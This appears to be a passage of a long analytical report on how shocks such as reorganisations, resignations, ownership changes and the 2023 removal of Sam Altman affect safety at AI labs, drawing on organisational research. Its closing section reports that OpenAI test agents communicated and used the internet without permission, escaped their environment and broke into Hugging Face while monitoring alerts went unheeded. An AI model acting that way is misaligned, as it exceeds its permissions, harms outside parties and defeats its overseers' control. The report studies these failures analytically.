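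These kinds of harm can compound. Suppose five people notice a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, this falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If departures leave only two people who would notice the problem, but they are not afraid, it is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. With both departures and fear, it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Real colleagues also take cues from each other, so one person's silence makes the next person's more likely, and the actual chance could be even lower.

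It is hard to measure any of this across many organisations, since nobody records the warnings that staff decided not to give.

### Threat rigidity

A threatened organisation may respond badly even if it has lost nobody. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that threats affect individuals, groups and whole organisations in similar ways. People under threat take in less information, from fewer sources, and control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Together, these changes make the organisation more likely to fall back on what it has practised most.

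An AI lab's most practised response may well be to release products. OpenAI's "code red" fits the theory, since the company reacted to strong rivals by concentrating on ChatGPT. But a calm and well-informed manager might have done the same, so we can't tell from this episode whether the theory is right.

Staw and colleagues expected a group to unite, back its leaders and play down dissent when it blames a threat on outsiders and thinks it can win. When the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted that it would lose cohesion, its leaders would become less secure and its members would disagree openly. What staff believe about a shock should therefore affect what happens to warnings. If they blame a hostile press or a rival's pay offers, a colleague with doubts may seem disloyal. If they blame their own managers, people will probably speak more freely, though there may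 be nobody left with the authority to act on what they say.

According to Staw and colleagues, the familiar response is often correct when conditions change gradually, but sticking to it becomes dangerous when they change so much that past experience no longer applies. For example, rerunning last year's safety tests might be a lab's familiar response to a new model, but it could be a serious mistake if the model has abilities that the old ones lacked.

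The evidence behind the theory is old and rather loose. Staw and colleagues reviewed existing research and collected no new data, and much of what they cited on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed later research and still asked researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity. The theory gives good reasons to watch for centralised decisions and missing information after a shock, but no way to estimate how likely they are.

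### Renewed attention, and how fast it fades

A shock can also interrupt drift by bringing in a new manager who doesn't know the local habits. The new manager may ask why each check exists, which a comfortable, long-serving manager might never do. If the answers show that staff have stopped running some of the checks, the new manager can have them run again.

Drug factories provide some evidence that a shock can weaken or strengthen safety. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (2012) uses years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records to track how well plants around the world kept to their quality routines. Adherence tended to decay over time, and inspections halted the decay. Acquisitions appeared to halt it too, but mergers appeared to make it worse. One plausible explanation is that a buyer imposes its own procedures, while two merging companies spend months arguing about whose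 to keep. If so, a shock restores discipline only if someone brings a clear idea of how to do the work.

Accidents also renew attention to safety, at least for a while. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory of this from two NASA space shuttle disasters and tests it on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent new warning to its label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The paper interprets these changes as a shift of attention from innovation to safety.

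The shift did not last. As the error receded into the past, companies returned to other goals, which led to further errors. Polidoro said that no company in the sample was equally good at two competing goals, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). This is in tension with the claim by executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic that safety and capability do not inherently conflict.

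However, counts of patents and trials only indirectly measure what managers care about. A regulator may demand more trials after an error whether or not the company has learned anything. The study also looks at serious errors, which are accidents rather than organisational shocks, so it supports the idea of renewed attention only by analogy.

The study is more directly relevant to how organisations forget the lessons of an accident. The researchers list staff turnover, reorganisation and new executives among the causes, along with complacency and pressure from investors. A reorganisation might therefore strengthen safety soon after an accident, when new managers may arrive with orders to fix things, but weaken it two years later, when they may be replacing the last people who remember why a tedious precaution exists.

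### New owners and new managers

A shock can improve safety by removing someone who blocks a safer practice. For example, a lab's safety staff might have asked for years to monitor its AI agents more closely, while an executive refused because monitoring slows the engineers down. If the executive leaves and the successor agrees to the monitoring, safety improves. But if the executive refused because of pressure from rivals, the successor will face the same pressure and will probably refuse too.

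Changes of ownership are a useful test of how shocks affect safety, because new owners often bring new managers and goals, and because researchers can follow many sales.

From the late 1990s, American electric utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners, who sold power in a competitive market rather than at regulated prices, would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at reactors the utilities kept, which removes any trend common to the whole industry. It reports that safety improved at the sold reactors, with fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers, even though the reactors were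 producing more electricity.

The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as problems in the data and methods of such studies. They then found a much smaller effect of a sale on emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper the same year. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that the sales made reactors less safe. But Hausman acknowledges that a catastrophe is too rare to show up in data like these, so the study relies on the assumption that plants with few small problems also have a lower risk of a disaster.

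The evidence from nursing homes is much more worrying. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that these firms bought between 2000 and 2017, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients. A simple comparison with other homes suggested that buyouts raised deaths by only about 2%.

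That figure was misleading because the homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a person is, so distance works a bit like a lottery that sends similar patients to different owners. They estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11%.

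The researchers also looked for the reasons. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were concentrated among patients at relatively low risk. Interest payments rose by more than 200%. A remaining weakness is that the method only partly accounts for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy.

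Yet the same kind of buyer seems to have made other workplaces safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) covers 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and more than 13,000 of their workplaces. Annual injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to similar workplaces under other owners. The fall appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that companies were just hiding injuries.

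Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely at every level. Replacing the chair or adding directors made no detectable difference to how much injuries fell, and they fell by less where the chief executive had been replaced. This counts against the idea that a company becomes safer mainly by replacing its chief executive, although owners may be more likely to do so at a company with deeper problems. Injuries also seemed to fall by less at companies that had borrowed more.

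### Why the effects differ

The best explanation for these different results is probably who pays when safety fails. A reactor earns large profits while it runs, so an incident that forces a long shutdown is very expensive for its owner. Workplace violations bring fines. Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. In both cases, even an owner who cares only about money has a reason to prevent accidents.

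A nursing home has less to lose from poor care, because the government provides about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, many patients can't judge their care, and poor quality ratings put off few customers. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell most in homes that depended heavily on Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. They also cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased the availability of nurses in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. Competition seems able to protect safety when customers notice differences in care.

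AI labs resemble both the reactors and the nursing homes. If a model insults customers or deletes their files, its maker soon loses business, so new managers have a good reason to fix the problem. But customers can't easily tell whether a lab has properly tested a model's ability to help build weapons, and most of the victims of a disaster would be outsiders. Hausman argues that a reactor company's own losses in a catastrophe are limited, so its incentives to prevent one are too weak, and the good results depend on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. No regulator has comparable day-to-day control over AI labs. Shocks that put managers who are more commercially minded in charge may therefore reduce small, embarrassing failures while doing little about the largest dangers, or even making them worse.

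Hausman adds that an owner who expects a plant to close soon might skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. A lab that expects to lose the race, or to run out of money, might reason the same way.

The effect also depends on what the shock adds and removes. The factories gained monitoring, the nursing homes lost hours of basic care, and the teaching hospitals lost experience but kept their supervisors. The same distinction matters at an AI lab, where a reorganisation might double the number of people monitoring AI agents, or might move those people to a product team while leaving the agents in place.

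### Warnings from people who leave

People who leave a lab can tell outsiders what they know. If the public and lawmakers believe them and demand better rules, a departure from one lab could make every lab safer. The resignations of three researchers in 2026 show how this can work and where it can fail.

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its safeguards research team. He resigned on 9 February 2026 to find work that better reflected his values, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises that went beyond AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The headline of NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called the letter "cryptic", and it is hard to see how a lawmaker could have acted on such a broad warning.

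Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the same day, after two years of work on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained her decision in an essay for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she worried that ads built on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them. She did not object to advertising in principle. Her warning was narrower than Sharma's, but a regulator could investigate it.

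On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over its race with OpenAI, after three years of research at the two companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon also urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

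Coxon had a much larger audience than the other two. His post passed 100 million views within days, while Sharma's drew about 1 million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. SiliconANGLE reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

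Coxon's wider reach doesn't show that he had more important things to reveal. Sharma had spent two and a half years at Anthropic and led a safety team for part of that time, while Coxon had been there for four months. Lichtenberg points out that many Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, so the public was readier to hear bad news about AI. He also describes "availability cascades", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

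Coxon was unusually credible in one respect, because he left Anthropic without any shares. Employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and he told Axios that he left before then (*Scoop*, 2026). Some people suspect labs of exaggerating the power of AI to attract investors, but Coxon no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

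The political effect is also easy to overstate. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the American government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. Sanders was working on legislation before Coxon resigned, and the Trump administration was opposing limits on AI and stressing competition with China. Coxon probably brought more attention to a debate that was already under way, but statements and promised bills don't by themselves make labs safer.

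One objection to resigning in protest is that the lab loses a cautious employee. Suppose eight people in a team of 20 would vote to delay a risky release. If four of them resign and nobody replaces them, the cautious share falls from 40% to 25%. If less worried people fill their posts, it falls to 20%. The team may then make worse decisions in private for years after the public has forgotten the resignations.

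How much a lab loses when someone leaves depends on that person's job. Sharma ran a safety team, so his departure directly reduced Anthropic's safety capacity unless a successor was just as good. Coxon researched how to train AI models, so his departure slightly weakened both Anthropic's ability to build them and its internal debate.

Staff can sometimes speak publicly without resigning, too. Hubinger backed Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. So did Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there and wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reports. Both kept their access to models and colleagues. But they were replying to Coxon, and far fewer people might have listened if nobody had resigned. Staff may be most persuasive when one person leaves and well-placed colleagues confirm the story from inside. That depends on the lab tolerating staff who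 speak publicly, and a chilling effect would silence those colleagues.

### Does disruption buy time?

Some people who fear advanced AI argue that disruption makes a lab safer by slowing it down. If a leading lab loses six months to quarrels and hiring, the world has six more months to work out how to control powerful systems and to write laws. They also argue that the lab's competitors might then feel less pressure and slow down too.

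The first problem is that rivals keep working. Suppose three labs would each build a dangerously capable model in 24, 27 and 36 months. A shock that delays the leader by six months moves its date to month 30, but the second lab still gets there in month 27, so the world gains only three months. If the same shock hits the second or third lab instead, the world gains no time. The delay could be shorter still if people who leave the disrupted lab take their knowledge to its rivals. And if the new leader is more careless than the old one, the world may be less safe overall, even with three extra months.

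The second problem is that the disrupted lab's safeguards may weaken faster than its progress slows. A lab with 1,000 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety, might lose 30 people, including ten from safety. That would be a quarter of its safety staff but only about 2% of everyone else. The lab would build its next model almost as quickly but check it much less well. Disruption makes a lab safer in this way only if it slows the building of models more than it weakens the checks on them, and because safety teams are small, there is no reason to expect that.

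Slower training also doesn't reduce the risk from models that already exist. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and so were Anthropic models that gained access to real computer systems the same summer. Controlling models like these takes monitoring and experienced staff.

A deliberate pause could avoid some of these problems, since a lab can stop building while its safety staff keep working. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations after the incidents while they added monitoring and other safeguards. A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, states that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Yet according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training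 a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. It is unclear whether this was the run it had held back, but any pause in training the most powerful models was evidently short.

Technical accidents led to these pauses, and there is little reason to expect an organisational shock to have the same effect. A new chief executive or a broken-up safety team doesn't give anybody a reason to switch off the computers. A shock gains time if it leads managers to stop training until they have rebuilt the safety staff, but if they keep to the old schedule with fewer people checking the work, any time gained goes to their rivals.

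## The removal and return of Sam Altman in 2023

Managers, owners or departing staff start most shocks at AI labs, but the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 began when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive it was supposed to oversee. It is therefore the best test so far of whether an official overseer can act against the head of an AI lab, and of how the attempt affects safety.

### Who controlled OpenAI

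OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019, to pay for computing power and staff, it added a company that could take investors' money. A cap limited what those investors could earn, and any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. Under a hypothetical cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

The non-profit's board controlled OpenAI. Most directors were independent and held no shares. The idea was that directors with no money at stake could stop the company from doing something profitable but dangerous. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit arm (Crouse, 2023, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*) but had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that the arrangement had made her "cautiously optimistic", but that it needed managers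 to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, so the three outsiders could do it if Sutskever joined them.

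### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the technology chief, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day. Three more people also resigned, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

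Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The board also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described both conversations under oath in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. He opposed the merger and did not know which side had suggested it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

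McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On Sunday, talks about Altman's return broke down, and the board replaced Murati, who had been campaigning to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

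On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would form a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff threatened in a published letter to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, according to DatacenterDynamics. Tech Monitor reported that an early version had 505 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

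Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. OpenAI's structure did not change, so the new board had the same legal power to dismiss Altman as the old one.

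### Why the board acted

Nobody seriously disputes that the directors stopped trusting Altman, but people disagree about whether he deserved to lose their trust and how much their distrust had to do with safety.

The departing directors had demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development.

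Fortune (2024) reported that Toner also rejected the popular theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board, and blamed Altman's dishonesty. The crisis is therefore a poor example of rivalry between labs turning a dispute about speed into a dismissal. Competition seems to explain Altman's return better than his removal, since his supporters had much more leverage once a rich company had offered to hire all of them.

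However, trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, because a board can't judge whether a lab is safe if the chief executive doesn't tell it what the lab is doing. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had objected to not being told in advance. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a Reuters story that 93.5 The Lloyd carried. The directors could have worried about safety in this broad sense without thinking that any particular product was dangerous.

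The new board commissioned the review and published only its own short summary of it, so outsiders can't check the conclusions. Zilis said this lack of openness worried her more than anything else about the affair.

Much of the newer evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit's mission in order to enrich insiders. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits. The witnesses spoke under oath and faced hostile questions, but no court has decided whose account of 2023 is true.

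Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people involved.

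One accusation in the memo bears directly on safety. It concerns what Altman had told Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by an internal safety board. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. At the trial, Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely claimed that it didn't need one. Their expert on non-profits, David Schizer, testified that no board should accept such behaviour. But expert witnesses like him assume that the facts they are given are true, so his testimony doesn't show that Altman behaved this way.

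Murati herself similarly testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all describe much the same pattern, but their accounts are not all independent, because Sutskever relied on Murati and the directors relied partly on Sutskever. The complaints about ChatGPT's release are stronger evidence because Toner and Zilis knew first-hand what the board had heard. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI years earlier and runs Anthropic, also kept critical notes about Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

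Several of these people had other reasons to dislike Altman. Amodei leads a rival, and Sutskever complained in his memo that Altman had set Pachocki against him. But Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, since he estimated at the trial that his stake in it was worth about $7 billion.

The directors may also have been protecting themselves. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A month later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

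### What happened to the people working on safety

Almost nobody left OpenAI for good that week, so the immediate damage to safety capacity was on the board. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the three directors who lost their seats had all focused on AGI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, who had run or advised large organisations including Sony and the Gates Foundation. The board also created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The crisis clearly caused these changes, which left the board with less knowledge of AI safety but more management experience and a new source of warnings.

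It is less clear how far the crisis caused the losses that followed. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned. The team studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it after they left.

Sutskever said that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which became Safe Superintelligence. He may well have meant it, but he had also tried to remove Altman, failed and lost his board seat. The crisis probably at least hastened his departure, but he might have left anyway, because his relationship with Altman had already been bad for a year or more.

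Leike's reasons for resigning point more towards gradual drift than towards the crisis. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, a much longer period than the six months since Altman's return. According to press reports, the Superalignment team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. The crisis could still have weakened Leike's position, since his co-leader no longer sat on the board and could do less to defend the team's budget.

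The departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, told Goldman that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024, a loss of about 47% in eight months. If a quarter of the group normally left each year, about five would have gone in that time rather than 14, so ordinary turnover does not explain the loss well. But both headcounts are Kokotajlo's estimates, and some people who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work.

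Kokotajlo called the departures from OpenAI a "slow and steady exodus" of people "individually giving up". His own doubts about the company's culture began before the crisis, which he said "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. The crisis seems to have convinced him, and perhaps others, that the company would not change direction. If so, it led people who had long been unhappy to resign, and a lab with fewer unhappy staff might have lost far fewer people after the same five-day crisis.

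OpenAI was also growing fast, reaching about 1,700 employees by October 2024. If about 30 people worked on AGI safety at the time of the crisis, they were about 4% of the staff, and the 16 who remained were less than 1% of the larger staff. Even if none of the 30 had left, their share would have fallen below 2%, so growth caused more than half of the decline.

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked, in October 2024. The team had studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would hold too much power. Campbell could have taken another job at OpenAI, but left because she saw no role there that would let her continue the same work. She said the company had become more commercial during her years there, which again suggests drift.

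Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned at the same time. He wanted more independence and said that the limits on what he could publish had become too great. He had been one of the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, so he is unlikely to have resigned in protest at it. The team ended eleven months after the crisis, and there is little evidence that the crisis was the cause. Some of its projects went to the mission alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026.

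During this period OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These changes partly restored formal oversight while the number of specialists fell.

### The change of legal form

OpenAI finished turning its capped-profit arm into a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company, and Taylor chairs both boards.

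Schizer testified that the non-profit had given up a lot of value without properly checking what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the non-profit's remaining stake was worth about $200 billion. That is a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion valuation (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The sum could pay for a great deal of safety research. But we can't tell from the stake's value or the Foundation's legal control whether its directors would stop a dangerous release that the company wanted.

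OpenAI most likely changed its structure because it needed money. It had already done so for that reason in 2019, and investors made the new conversion a condition of OpenAI keeping the $6.6 billion they invested in 2024. The crisis may have made them more insistent, because they had just watched four directors put the company at risk without warning them. The crisis probably affected the timing and terms of the conversion more than the decision itself.

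### Was the board powerless?

Many people concluded from the crisis that formal oversight can't survive a revolt by staff and investors. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but people with no vote reversed its decision. Although employees couldn't remove directors and Microsoft had no board seat, together they could take away the people and money that OpenAI needed.

The argument also depends on the threat of mass resignation being credible. Such threats are usually weak because most people can't afford to lose their jobs, but Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft also licensed OpenAI's technology and had invested $10 billion in 2023, and Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Former OpenAI staff could therefore probably have resumed much of their work at Microsoft.

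This made the board's last resort, letting OpenAI collapse, much less useful. Many of the same researchers might have built similar models at Microsoft, with no non-profit board to oversee them.

But the employees never had to carry out their threat to leave. Signing was easier than resigning, and some of the 747 might have stayed. People also had more reason to sign as the list grew, because they risked being left behind in an empty company. Sutskever said he signed to save OpenAI from destruction, so his signature did not show renewed trust in Altman.

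The weakest premise is that staff would have revolted whatever the board told them. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, yet wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also said the board had not followed a process people could trust. Shear, who had been in the job for only a couple of days, asked for evidence. Better evidence and a fairer process might have kept both on the board's side, and their support might have changed other people's minds.

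The old directors could not make Altman's dismissal last, but they were not powerless. They kept one of their own on the board, kept Altman off it for more than three months and obtained an outside investigation.

### Or did it use a sound power badly?

The other common view is that the board's power was sound but the directors used it badly, and they clearly did. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable and did not conduct a full inquiry, warn important people or let Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. His memo suggested people the directors could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had contacted them. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

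It is harder to say whether the board could have prepared properly. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". If the directors had interviewed a dozen executives, Altman would probably have heard about it and started organising his defence. It would have been fairer to suspend him while outside lawyers investigated, and WilmerHale's later review took only three months. But Altman could have phoned staff as easily during a suspension as after a dismissal.

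Microsoft was an even bigger obstacle. If it had agreed in advance not to hire OpenAI's staff as a group, the letter would have been much less threatening. But to get that agreement, the directors would have had to reveal their plan to a company that held 49% of the for-profit arm and had little reason to help them. A well-prepared board might still have failed for this reason.

The directors also depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew, which weakened their power to dismiss him in a way that preparation couldn't fix. Once they stopped believing him, they had to rely on second-hand stories and screenshots. A board with its own safety staff, or regular private access to the company's safety researchers, would have had better evidence and might have noticed problems sooner.

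On the evidence, poor preparation best explains why the board lost within five days. But the board also depended on Altman for information and on Microsoft for money, so it is doubtful that good preparation alone would have been enough.

The defeat may also have made the board's power to remove the chief executive harder to use again. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson argue in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a board almost always loses credibility when it reverses a decision mainly because of outside pressure, and that the revolt could encourage employees elsewhere to defy their boards. Murati testified that the problems with Altman's management continued after he returned. The new board had all the old board's legal powers but kept him. Perhaps it thought he was the right leader, but any director who disagreed would have known that the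 last attempt to remove him had failed.

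## OpenAI in 2026: reorganisation, a security incident and dismissals

In 2026, less than three years after its board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, lost several safety leaders within weeks and dismissed three safety researchers. In the middle of this, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The dates of these events only partly support the idea that turmoil had led OpenAI to stop watching its models.

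### The order of events

OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team early in 2026, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer. In April, Fidji Simo's medical leave led to a wider reshuffle that spread responsibilities across the top executives (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026).

The main source on the break-in is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* draws on the technical report and mentions an alert on 27 June that OpenAI left out of the shorter account. The earliest dated source on the staff changes is Zeff's (2026) WIRED article of 10 July, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave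 their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet, both without permission | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Axios |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident; its leaders do not know about the May sighting, and evaluations later resume | OpenAI |
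| 6–10 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6; Achiam, Simo and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, tell staff they are leaving their posts; news of the merger comes out | Zeff |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI |
| End of July | OpenAI reportedly breaks up its Preparedness team, which it denies | The Next Web |
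| By 26 August | OpenAI pauses some training and delays its Astra model | Axios |
| 28 September | News comes out that OpenAI has shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Reuters |
| 28 September to 4 October | OpenAI dismisses Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Korbak and colleagues |
| 8 October | The three write to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies | Korbak and colleagues |

### When did the merger happen?

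If OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in April, the merger could have contributed to every missed warning in the table, but if it happened in July, most of those warnings had already been missed.

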